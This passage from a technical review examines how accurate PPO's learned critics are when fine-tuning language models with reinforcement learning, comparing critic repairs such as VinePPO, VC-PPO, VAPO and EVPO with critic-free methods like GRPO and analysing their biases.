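The result depends on which answers go into the calculation. In a batch of many prompts, the constant baseline is the mean over all of them, which is easy to beat. Pan and colleagues calculate explained variance separately for each prompt, so the critic has to beat that prompt's own mean. Within a prompt, the true values in our example have a variance of only 0.0025, and the formula gives

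(0.0025 − 0.02) / (0.0025 + 0.0875) ≈ −0.19

So the same critic scores 0.57 on the mixed batch and −0.19 within a prompt, where it adds noise.

### Critics for agents

The available figures for models that use tools or work in an environment are mostly explained variances. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained tool-using agents with PPO and reports final explained variances on held-out runs of 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.79 for a larger one. It estimates the advantage of each segment of a run as the difference between two critic predictions, and argues that a higher explained variance makes the sign of this difference more reliable. In the invented example, however, the sign is wrong 39% of the time at an explained variance of 0.88. Segments of an agent's run may be easier to rank than single steps of a calculation if each segment changes the chance of success more than a step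 does.

*T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, shows that a critic's accuracy can depend heavily on its training settings. In exploratory runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, the critic's explained variance was −39 when its learning rate was ten times the policy's and +0.11 when it was twenty times the policy's. At −39, subtracting the critic's prediction makes the variance of the advantage 40 times what it would be without a critic.

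An agent's critic is harder to check against sampled continuations. Zhang notes that feeding the text back to the model does not restore the outside environment, such as files the agent has edited. Unless researchers can restore that environment too, the continuations may estimate the value of a different state. Zhang's survey therefore treats a critic's output as only a proxy for credit until researchers have calibrated it against continuations or interventions.

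### Why the critics miss what happens within an answer

Suppose two steps have success rates near one half that differ by 0.05. We would need about 800 continuations from each step to measure this difference with a standard error of 0.025. The critic is usually trained on only one continuation, so its estimates have to rely on similar texts.

Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that this is why errors grow along a solution. Early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but it fits another of their results. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more diverse, did not help PPO, and at a temperature of 1.0 its training diverged.

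Li and colleagues tested how the number of states affects a critic's accuracy in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes, and for which the true values are known. When they enlarged the grid but kept the training settings the same, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate.

Training the critic to predict final scores also does little to teach it the values of single steps, because most steps barely change the chance of success. Kazemnejad and colleagues show an eight-step solution that finds the vertex of a parabola. Two steps, in which the model completes the square, raise the chance of success by 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six leave it unchanged. Most of the error a critic can remove comes from misjudging the difficulty of the prompt. In our invented example, a critic that predicts the final score from prompt difficulty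 alone has an average squared error of 0.09. Learning the exact value of every step would reduce this only to 0.0875, because the remaining error is due to chance.

Sparse rewards make the problem worse. With γ = λ = 1, the critic's target at every token is the same final score R. Li and colleagues split its squared error over one answer into two terms:

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v_t − v̄)²

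Here v_t is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the mean prediction over the answer. The second term is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so Li and colleagues argue that the loss implicitly penalizes variation among them.

Despite this penalty, a critic minimises its expected loss by predicting the true values, even though they vary more than flat predictions. Suppose an answer starts with a value of 0.5, and a decisive step takes it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. A critic that predicts 0.5 throughout has an expected squared error of 0.25 both before and after the step, while one that predicts the true values has an error of 0.25 before and 0.09 after. The penalty can hinder the critic's learning only while the critic is still unable to recognise the decisive step.

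Li and colleagues' second explanation is that neighbouring states differ by only one token, so the critic represents them almost identically, and an update at one position pushes the predictions around it in the same direction. They found that the critic's gradients were highly similar for nearby tokens and less similar for distant ones. Training the critic on a few widely spaced positions made its predictions follow the true values more closely. This supports their account, but the change weakens both the variance penalty and the overlap between updates, so the result doesn't establish which matters more.

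Finally, the policy changes while the critic is learning, so the values the critic must predict keep changing too. This probably matters most early on. Pan and colleagues trained an agent on the puzzle game Sokoban and found that the critic's explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps. The policy learned faster when they first trained the critic alone for 200 steps. But the changing policy can't fully explain the critics' errors. Wang and colleagues trained critics on fixed policies, as did Chen, Dong and colleagues, and those critics still failed to track how the value changes within an answer.

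Some of the error is probably systematic. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) trained two critics from the same pretrained model on the same data. The two behaved almost identically, and averaging their predictions brought little improvement. Shared errors like these are also less likely to average out over successive updates.

### PPO improves the models anyway

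Several of these papers also report how well PPO trained the policy. The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, with GRPO for comparison. The benchmarks and training settings vary between papers, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Source | Model | Before | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.0 | 34.6 | 35.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.1 | 37.5 | 38.5 |
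| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.0 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.6 | 48.5 | 47.9 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 14.2 | 43.5 | 45.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 16.0 | 47.9 | 48.3 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.2 | 37.3 | 37.9 |

PPO improved every model, often by 20 points or more, and its scores were always within two points of GRPO's. Results on code were less consistent. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with PPO, its scores rose on three coding benchmarks but fell on two, including LiveCodeBench, where its score went from 61.9% to 57.6%.

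The choice of λ largely explains how PPO can work with such critics. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values between 0.95 and 1 and found that 1 worked best. Liang and colleagues also used 1, as did Li and colleagues. At λ = 1, the critic's error shifts the advantage by an amount that depends only on the state, so it cancels in the expected gradient. The final score then determines on average which steps become more likely, and the critic's ranking of the next steps has no direct influence. A critic that estimates only how hard the prompt is therefore serves as a reasonable baseline, much like GRPO's group mean, which would also explain why PPO and GRPO score so similarly.

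Wang and colleagues argue that the wrong signs reverse the relative credit of neighbouring tokens. This is true within a single sampled answer, but at λ = 1 the reversals cancel when we average over all answers the policy could give. Li and colleagues make the same distinction and add that the errors can still affect a finite batch or determine which samples PPO clips.

Pan and colleagues tested for this remaining harm by adding random noise to the predictions of a fully trained critic on FrozenLake. Performance fell steadily as the noise grew and collapsed completely at a standard deviation of 10. With their advantage estimate, such noise cannot bias the expected gradient, so the decline must have come from the extra variance and clipping.

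Smaller errors of the kind that real critics make also impair training. Liu and colleagues found that a 0.6-billion-parameter critic could help train an 8-billion-parameter policy, but the policy improved less than with a full-sized critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO, and it reached 42.8% on the MATH test problems. The model did better when they replaced the critic's predictions with averages over sampled continuations and left all other settings unchanged.

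## Can a language model's critic be made accurate enough?

At λ = 1, a critic only needs a rough estimate of each prompt's difficulty, but below 1 it must also rank the possible next steps correctly. The critics that researchers have measured on mathematics mostly fail to do this. Several groups have tried to fix them, and one of the earliest attempts uses no predictions.

### Sampled continuations instead of a critic

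Kazemnejad and colleagues call their algorithm VinePPO. At the start of each reasoning step, the policy writes K extra continuations of the text so far, and the value estimate is the average of their scores:

V̂(s) = [ R(1) + R(2) + … + R(K) ] / K

The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step gets this number. The policy doesn't train on the extra continuations, and the rest of PPO stays the same. By default, K is 9.

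All this sampling makes each iteration slower, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner on the same hardware:

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per iteration, compared with PPO | Up to 5 times longer | Up to 2 times longer |
| Gradient steps to match PPO's peak | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Total time to match PPO's peak | 3.0 times less | 1.51 times less |

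With RhoMath, raising K from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved accuracy each time. It also shortened training overall, because the better estimates saved more time than the extra sampling took.

These estimates are unbiased, so they average out to the true value over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off. If the true chance of success is 0.5, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 9), or about 0.17. The estimated advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.24. Most steps have a true advantage close to zero, and with errors this large they will often look clearly good or clearly bad. Even a step that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6 looks harmful 13% of the time and neutral another 13%.

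The noise is smaller when the model is nearly certain to succeed or fail. At a true value of 0.95, the standard error of one estimate is 0.07. This helps explain why 70–90% of VinePPO's value estimates fell within 0.05 of the reference value. An estimate from nine continuations is always a multiple of 1/9, so at a true value of 0.5 the nearest possible estimates, 4/9 and 5/9, both miss by more than 0.05. Most of the tested states must therefore have had values near 0 or 1.

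VinePPO probably did better than PPO because its estimates were less noisy. The PPO runs worked best at λ = 1, where the critic does not bias the expected gradient. But when the true value is 0.5, a token's estimated advantage there has a standard deviation of 0.5 even with a perfect critic, about twice VinePPO's 0.24.

If we treat each step as one action, VinePPO's estimate is the true advantage plus noise that averages to zero. Copying this estimate to every token in the step adds an error that depends only on the state. The exact clipped update would therefore still improve the policy, and the accuracy assumption fails only because a real batch is finite. More sampling reduces the noise slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

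The number of extra tokens also grows quickly with the length of the answer. If each continuation brings the answer to about its original length, a 1,000-token answer split into 100-token steps needs about 50,000 extra tokens, and a 30,000-token answer split into steps of the same size needs about 40 million.

### Pretraining the critic and giving it its own λ

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) kept the critic and investigated why PPO fails on long answers. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. With PPO's usual settings, the answers soon became much shorter and accuracy fell.

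Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so the predicted values rose along each answer. GAE turned every rise into a positive advantage. Early tokens had the most rises after them, so their advantages were the most inflated. The researchers argue that the model came to favour early tokens and so wrote shorter answers.

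An error that depends only on position is the same for every token the model could write next, so it cancels when those tokens are compared, except for the token that ends the answer. Suppose the critic's predictions are 0.5 too low for every unfinished answer. If the model stops now, the final score replaces the next prediction, and the estimated advantage is 0.5 too high. If the model continues for hundreds of tokens, the errors at the current and later states almost cancel at λ = 0.95, leaving a bias close to zero. Stopping therefore gets an undeserved bonus of about 0.5. At λ = 1 both estimates are 0.5 too high, so the bonus disappears.

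Yuan and colleagues found a second problem in the critic's training target. At λ = 0.95, the targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of the critic's own earlier predictions. Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes:

- In value pretraining, a frozen policy writes answers and the critic trains on their final scores before reinforcement learning starts. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining led to overfitting.
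- The critic and the policy use separate values of λ. The critic's target uses λ = 1, so it is simply the final score, while the policy's advantage keeps a λ below 1.

With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. Without the separate λ, VC-PPO scored 29.4%. (The paper's introduction gives a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but the higher figure comes from a run with twice the token limit.)

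The best λ for the policy was below 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. At 0.95, the training signal for most of a long answer came from the critic's predictions alone. Either pretraining had produced a critic that ranked tokens better than those in the previous measurements, or the reduction in noise outweighed the critic's mistakes. We can't tell which, because Yuan and colleagues did not compare the predictions with sampled values.

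They argue that the policy can use any value function without additional bias. Their derivation shows this only for the prediction at the current state, which acts as a baseline. When λ is below 1, the advantage estimate also includes the predictions for later states and their errors.

### An adaptive λ, or none at all

A month later, the same group extended the method in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). *VAPO* made seven changes to PPO and raised its AIME 2024 score with the same base model from 5 to 60. DAPO, a critic-free method, had reached 50. The changes to the critic and to λ mattered most. The score dropped to 11 without value pretraining, 33 without the separate λ, 45 without a λ that adapts to the answer's length, and 46 without a wider upper clipping limit. Removing any one of the other three changes gave a score between 53 and 55.

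The adaptive rule for an answer of l tokens is

λ = 1 − 1 / (α · l)

with α = 0.05. An answer of 1,000 tokens gets λ = 0.98, and one of 10,000 gets 0.998. The effective window of GAE is then always 5% of the answer. For tokens in the first three quarters of an answer, however, the final score still has a weight below 1%. *VAPO* thus relies on its critic almost as heavily as VC-PPO does.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, got good results with a method that relies much less on the critic's accuracy. They used plain PPO with λ = 1 on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The critic started from the same base model with a random output layer. The trained model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 47.0% that DeepSeek had reported for a model trained from the same base, and needed a tenth of the training steps.

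Each batch contained 64 answers to each of 128 prompts and was used for one policy update and 12 critic updates. Because the policy took only one step per batch, every probability ratio was exactly 1 when the gradient was computed, and clipping had no effect. The update was then an ordinary policy gradient step with the critic as a baseline, except that the advantages were rescaled in each batch, so the setup avoided the accuracy problem without solving it.

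When Hu, Zhang and colleagues tried λ = 0.95, reward rose slowly and answer length became unstable. Yuan and colleagues had found 0.95 far better than 1, but only after pretraining their critic. A critic that starts with large errors would do more harm at λ = 0.95 than at λ = 1, so pretraining could explain the disagreement, although the setups differ in many other ways.

Later work also suggests that new critics need help at the start of training. *S3AC* (2026) reports that the initial policy produces few long, correct answers for the critic to learn from, and that the newly added output layer can dominate the early gradients.

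### Changing the critic's output and training target

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tests the standard recipe for faults by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve. Any sound method should bring the training reward close to 100% on these problems. With PPO and λ = 1, the reward rose and then collapsed.

Training became stable when the clipping rule limited the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. With a ratio limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before clipping takes effect, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. The collapse doesn't contradict the stable PPO runs in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, because the policy in this experiment took four steps on each batch, so clipping could take effect.

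Qi and colleagues then lowered λ to 0.99 to expose the policy to the critic's errors. Training became unstable again, and they made three changes in turn:

- They limited the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. An ordinary output layer can produce any number, and theirs had predicted success probabilities below 0 and above 1.
- They trained the critic on final scores, as VC-PPO does. With the usual target, explained variance had quickly approached 1 while the policy was still unstable, because the target contained the critic's own predictions.
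- They stopped dividing the advantages by their standard deviation in each batch. As the policy approaches the optimum, true advantages shrink towards zero, and this division enlarges whatever noise is left.

Finally, they adopted the adaptive λ with α = 0.4. In their test, learning was fastest with λ = 0.99, but accuracy on new problems soon declined. Setting λ = 1 avoided this decline but slowed learning, and the adaptive rule gave the best compromise. *Le Critique* reports a similar result from a side experiment with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, where λ = 0.999888 gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1.

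These settings look alike but differ enormously in how much they rely on the critic. For an answer of 8,192 tokens, the final score has the following weight in the first token's advantage:

| Method | λ for the policy | Weight of the final score |
|---|---|---|
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | Effectively zero |
| VAPO | 0.9976 | 0.0000002% |
| Best Practice Critic Optimization | 0.9997 | 8% |
| *Le Critique*, side experiment | 0.999888 | 40% |
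| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 1 | 100% |

Qi and colleagues then trained on about 40,000 problems. Their method beat both a comparable critic-based recipe and Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their method sampled one answer per prompt and Dr. GRPO sampled 16, but both used the same total number of answers per update. Their method also beat Dr. GRPO on one of two 30-billion-parameter models and did about equally well on the other. These comparisons don't account for the computation and memory the critic needs.

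Keeping predictions in range removes absurd errors but doesn't make the rest accurate. A critic that always predicts 0.5 also stays within the range.

### Smaller critics and extra information

Liu and colleagues proposed AsyPPO, which replaces the full-sized critic with two small ones and averages their predictions. Averaging helps only if the critics make different mistakes. If their errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the error of the average has (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance, so averaging removes half the variance when the errors are uncorrelated but only 5% when their correlation is 0.9.

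AsyPPO divides the answers to each prompt between the two critics so that their mistakes differ. Both critics learn about every prompt, but from different answers. (The abstract's reference to separate "prompt shards" suggests instead that the critics get different prompts.) Compared with training both critics on the same data, this made their predictions differ noticeably more and improved the policy more. Liu and colleagues report that AsyPPO improved on ordinary PPO by more than 6% with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% with 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies. Peak memory use fell by 20%.

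AsyPPO also uses disagreement between the critics to select training data. It sets the advantage to zero in the states where they agree most, on the assumption that the policy would learn little from them. This treats every action in a state alike, so it doesn't rank actions wrongly, but it gives those states no weight in the update, and mirror learning requires every state to have some. Critics that agree may also be inaccurate, since both can make the same mistake.

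Other groups give the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as the reference answer. This doesn't change the true value of a partial answer, because the prompt fixes the reference answer and the policy never reads it, but it makes the value easier to predict. Without the reference answer, a critic judging a half-filled Sudoku grid would have to solve much of the puzzle to know whether the entries so far are right.

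*Le Critique* tested giving the critic extra information, using a 4-billion-parameter policy at λ = 1. This raised explained variance in all four experiments and produced the highest training rewards, with the largest gain on Sudoku. In a task about predicting what programs do, the critic received only the three other answers to the same prompt and their scores, without a reference answer. An ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean on this task, but the informed one did better. Liang and colleagues likewise gave their critic other answers to the same prompt, already checked for correctness. Explained variance rose, and the policy became more accurate than with any other method they tested.

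Better predictions do not always produce a better policy, though. Qi and colleagues trained a model on open-ended prompts, and another model graded its responses against a written rubric. Showing the critic the rubric raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) argues that critics fail partly because their internal representation doesn't match how the policy uses earlier text, and that learning values for single tokens is not inherently unsuitable for language models.

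### Using the critic only where it helps

A critic that is unreliable early in training or on some prompts can still be useful later or on other prompts. Pan and colleagues used this idea in explained variance policy optimization (EVPO), which switches between two baselines. For each prompt, EVPO calculates the critic's explained variance over the sampled answers. If it is positive, EVPO uses the critic's estimate as the baseline. Otherwise, it uses the mean score of the answers.

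The table gives each method's best success rate during training, in per cent. Sokoban and FrozenLake are grid puzzles, and WebShop is a simulated shopping website.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| Mathematics | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

Each figure comes from only 32 prompts, with 16 attempts at each, so the small gain on mathematics could be chance, but the gain on Sokoban is much too large for that. Pan and colleagues also tried switching at explained variances between −0.2 and 0.2, and zero worked best.

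Pan and colleagues prove that EVPO's advantage estimates never have higher variance than those from the better of its two baselines. But the proof uses the true explained variance, which the algorithm has to estimate from a few answers. The theorem also doesn't establish that the advantage estimates are accurate. They considered mixing the two baselines in the ideal proportion, but this would require the variance of the critic's errors, which they could not calculate without knowing the true values.

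The switch can also introduce bias. *Le Critique* warns against using a batch's scores to choose the baseline for training on that same batch, because the baseline then depends on the sampled actions and no longer cancels out of the expected gradient. EVPO chooses its baseline this way. The alternative in *Le Critique*, TETHER, uses a weighted average of the critic's prediction and the mean score of the other answers, with the weight set from earlier batches only. TETHER beat the critic alone on all four tasks. It beat the group mean on two, matched it on one and did worse on Sudoku.

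*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey et al., 2026) came closest to enforcing the accuracy assumption during training. Its critic is the policy network itself, which reads a partial proof and outputs a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the policy has solved the problem before, the critic also receives that solution.

At first, the policy completes a group of continuations from some point in an earlier attempt. The difference between their mean score and the critic's prediction at that point is the critic's measured error. Wen and colleagues begin to rely on the critic for a problem when three conditions hold:

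1. The average error over all problems in the last five training steps is below a threshold.
2. The latest error on this problem is below a stricter threshold.
3. The policy has solved the problem at least once.

From then on, the policy usually writes only the next 10,000 tokens of each continuation, though a full answer can be up to 50,000 tokens long. The critic scores the text at that point, and the advantage is this score minus the group's average. This calculation doesn't use the final result, which corresponds to λ = 0 with very large actions. For a quarter of these problems, the policy still finishes its answers so the team can keep checking the critic.

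Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on olympiad proofs. With their method, its best score on a separate set of proof problems was 20.57%, against 18.50% with GRPO, and it passed GRPO's best score using 2.5 times less computation to generate text. Progress stopped early without the accuracy check. It also levelled off sooner with chunks of 2,000 tokens, perhaps because a shorter chunk changes the chance of success less, so the critic's errors matter more.

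Their check measures the error in each value, but the update depends on differences between values. If the critic overrates every chunk in a group by 0.1, the errors cancel. But if two chunks' true values differ by 0.15, and the critic underrates the better one by 0.1 and overrates the other by 0.1, it ranks them in the wrong order.

### Do these studies measure the error in the advantage?

Most papers that train a critic do not test how well it ranks possible next steps. The evidence for VC-PPO, VAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero consists of benchmark scores and training curves. Best Practice Critic Optimization, EVPO and *Le Critique* also report the critic's explained variance against final scores, but this can be high even if the critic ranks steps badly. Liu and colleagues measured how much their critics disagree. Kazemnejad and colleagues did test how well VinePPO ranks next steps, but VinePPO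 has no trained critic.

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for measuring the critic's accuracy, because a repair to the critic can raise them without making the advantage estimates more accurate. The repair may instead reduce noise, stop the policy from cutting its answers short, or change which tokens PPO clips.

A direct test would take a modest amount of compute. We could take 10,000 separate reasoning steps, sample nine continuations from just before each step and nine from just after it, and compare the critic's advantage estimates with the sampled ones. Each sampled advantage would be noisy, but we can correct for the noise. The average squared difference between the critic's estimates and the sampled ones equals the critic's average squared error plus the variance of the sampling noise, which we can estimate from the continuations and subtract. If the critic's advantages were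 typically off by 0.1, the average squared error would be 0.01, and the test would measure it to within about 0.001. It would take 180,000 continuations, roughly as many as Open-Reasoner-Zero generated in 22 of its 1,200 training steps.

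## Does removing the critic restore the guarantee?

The mean score of a group of sampled answers estimates a prompt's value without a learned critic. Its only error is sampling error, which shrinks as the group grows. If the true success rate is 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with eight answers and 0.06 with 64. A critic, however, can stay biased no matter how many answers the model samples. Critic-free algorithms therefore seem more likely than PPO to meet the accuracy assumption.

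Hu and colleagues examine this in Theorems 4 to 9 of *SeeUPO*, where they check which combinations of estimator and update rule fit the mirror learning theorem. They reach these verdicts on the existing algorithms:

| Algorithm | Unit of the update | Single answer | Several turns | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | Converges | Converges | Needs a perfect critic |
| RLOO | Whole answer | Converges | No guarantee | Needs rewards without discounting |
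| GRPO | Token | No guarantee | No guarantee | Offset in the advantage |
| GSPO | Whole answer | Converges | No guarantee | Must not divide by the group's standard deviation |

The comparison is uneven. PPO passes if its critic is assumed to be perfect, but the critics researchers have measured are far from perfect. GRPO fails because of the estimate it actually uses. GSPO passes only in a modified form.

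### The offset in GRPO's advantages

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same number, the answer's score R minus the group mean. In a very large group, the mean equals V(s₀), the value of the prompt. If the model writes token a_t in state s_t, its final score averages Q(s_t, a_t), so the token's estimated advantage averages

Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s₀) = A(s_t, a_t) + [ V(s_t) − V(s₀) ]

(The mean over a group of G answers includes the answer's own score, which multiplies all of this by (G − 1)/G.) The term in square brackets is an offset that depends only on the state. It measures how much better this answer is going than the model's average answer to the same prompt.

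In the example of the sum from 1 to 100, the offset is zero at the first token, so the estimate for "Pair" is correct on average, at +0.3. "Pair" raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8, so the next token's estimate is on average 0.3 too high. If that token is a mistake that lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6, its true advantage is −0.2, but its estimate averages +0.1.

By Theorem 4, the REINFORCE gradient is unbiased when γ = 1, because state-only offsets cancel. With discounting, it is biased because the group estimate counts a reward k steps away in full instead of multiplying it by γ^k. Requiring γ = 1 is a minor restriction for single answers, where γ is usually 1.

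According to Theorem 7, GRPO loses the guarantee because clipping depends on the sign of the advantage, which the offset can reverse. But we have already seen that the exact clipped update tolerates any state-only offset. Also, when answers are simply right or wrong and λ = 1, GRPO clips each token on the same side as PPO with a perfect critic. PPO gives each token the advantage R − V(s_t), and GRPO gives it R − V(s₀). Values lie between 0 and 1, so both advantages are positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one.

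The offset does change the size of the estimates. Suppose the prompt has a value of 0.5 and the value has risen to 0.9 partway through the answer. GRPO then gives an advantage estimate of +0.5 if the answer turns out right and −0.5 if it turns out wrong, while the ideal PPO gives +0.1 and −0.9. The mean square of the estimates is 0.25 for GRPO and 0.09 for PPO, so GRPO's updates are noisier at that point.

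### The counterexample with sampled answers

Hu and colleagues support Theorem 7 with an example in which a good action and a bad one have true advantages of 2 and −5, estimated advantages of 12 and 5, and old probabilities of 5/7 and 2/7. As we saw, the exact clipped update halves the bad action's probability, so it does no harm. Hu and colleagues found harm because they maximised the bad action's term on its own.

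A sampled batch can consist of just that term, however. If a batch visits the state once and the model happens to take the bad action, the update raises the bad action's probability by 20%, to 12/35, and the average true advantage falls to −0.4. This happens two times in seven. Two visits are worse than one, because a sample of each kind produces a slightly stronger push towards the bad action. (The push is the estimate divided by the old probability, which is 17.5 for the bad action and 16.8 for the good one.)

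| Visits to the state in the batch | Chance that the update favours the bad action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 64 | 0.02% |

With the true advantages, the chance is zero in every row. Most partial answers occur only once in a batch, so the first row is closest to GRPO's situation, and the warning in *SeeUPO* is justified there. Even so, an update from one visit gains 0.6 on average, compared with 0.83 for the true advantages. In the earlier example with "Pair" and "Add", a similar procedure lost on average because the worse action was more common.

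### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

If the whole answer is treated as one action, the prompt is the only state and the offset is zero. According to Theorem 8, the group estimate can then be combined safely with clipping. According to Theorem 9, this does not hold for GSPO, because it divides each advantage by δ, the standard deviation of the group's scores.

The proof keeps the undivided advantage as the main term of the objective and treats everything else as drift. While all ratios stay within the clipping range, this drift is

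(1 − 1/δ) · (average of A under the new policy)

Mirror learning does not allow a negative drift. But with right-or-wrong scoring, δ is at most 0.5, so the drift is negative, and acts as a bonus, exactly when the new policy is better than the old one.

Alternatively, we can factor 1/δ out of each prompt's whole objective, since δ is the same for all answers to a prompt. This leaves the ordinary clipped objective with its valid drift, and 1/δ becomes part of the prompt's weight. Kuba and colleagues allow any positive weights that change continuously with the policy, including a fixed uniform distribution over states. The factoring fails only when the model always succeeds or always fails on a prompt, which makes δ zero, and implementations prevent division by zero by adding a small constant to δ. So the exact update, which can optimise each prompt separately, keeps its guarantee.

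A neural network shares its parameters between prompts, so the weights do matter. The division also biases the estimate, as *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out. GRPO calculates δ from the same few scores as the advantage, so the numerator and the denominator are not independent.

For right-or-wrong scoring, we can work out what this bias does. The average estimate for an answer depends only on whether the answer is right. It follows that the expected gradient for a prompt is the true gradient multiplied by a positive number. Averaging Â · R over a group gives the group's standard deviation, so this number is

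(average standard deviation of a group) / ( p(1 − p) )

where p is the success rate. It takes these values:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2% | 2.6 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

Success rates of 90% and 98% give the same values as 10% and 2%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts a "question-level difficulty bias". The bias is mild with groups of eight, because most groups on a very hard prompt contain no right answer and contribute nothing. At that group size, the weight never exceeds √7 (about 2.65).

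The weights can still make an update harmful. Suppose a model solves one prompt 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and a small change to a shared parameter would lower the first rate by 1 percentage point and raise the second by 0.4. The average success rate would fall. With groups of 64, the weighted sum of the two effects is −1 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 5.9 ≈ +0.4, so the expected update makes this change. With groups of eight, the sum is about −0.8, so the expected update moves the parameter the other way, which raises the average.

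In very large groups, the normalised update follows the gradient of an objective other than the average success rate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this objective as the average over prompts of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a prompt. Its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). According to the paper, both objectives are maximised when the model solves every prompt. If the model can't solve them all, the two can rank outcomes differently. Success rates of 60% and 50% on two prompts have a higher average than 100% and 2%, but the arcsine objective is higher for the second pair (3.43 against 3.34 in total).

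There is even a proof of improvement for the normalised update. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret the division as a separate step size for each prompt. They show that the objective for a prompt curves less when the variance of its scores is small, so a larger step is safe there. If the training uses exact gradients and each prompt has a single correct answer, every step raises the expected success rate on prompt i by at least

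‖∇J_i‖² / (5nX²C)

where J_i is the success rate on that prompt, n is the number of prompts, X measures the size of the model's features and C is an upper limit on the standard deviation of the scores. For REINFORCE without the division, they guarantee ‖∇J_i‖² / (2nX²). The division therefore gives the larger guarantee when C is below 0.4, which is possible for success rates below 20% or above 80%.

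Their proof assumes that the log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, up to a normalising constant, and that training on one prompt has no effect on the others. The second assumption rules out the harmful update in our two-prompt example. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly perpendicular early in training but interacted more later. They also propose IS-GRPO, a variant that chooses prompts in proportion to their standard deviation. Hard and easy prompts then get more weight per visit but fewer visits, and the two effects cancel on average.

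Experiments do not settle whether to divide by the group's standard deviation:

- Ge and colleagues found that it helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, compared with no division or with a single divisor for all prompts. With 7 billion parameters, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.
- *REINFORCE++* uses the standard deviation of the whole batch, which treats all prompts alike. With Qwen2.5-7B as an agent that solved mathematics problems by running Python code, this version averaged 24.1%, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%. The new version also used a different KL penalty, so the divisor may not explain the difference.
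- When Hu and colleagues tested their own algorithm on two agent benchmarks, the version without any division averaged 47.1%, although their theory supports it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gave 60.3%, and dividing by the batch's gave 60.8%.

*REINFORCE++* also warns that advantages explode when all the scores in a group are similar, since δ is then close to zero, but they are bounded because no score in a group of G can be more than √(G − 1) standard deviations from the mean. The danger is that dividing by δ makes tiny differences count as much as large ones. If a reward model gives eight answers scores that differ by only 0.001, those differences become as large as the ones between right and wrong answers.

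### Dividing by the length of the answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues found another bias in GRPO, which Theorems 4 to 9 do not cover. The original formula averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so it divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. This reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones and penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones.

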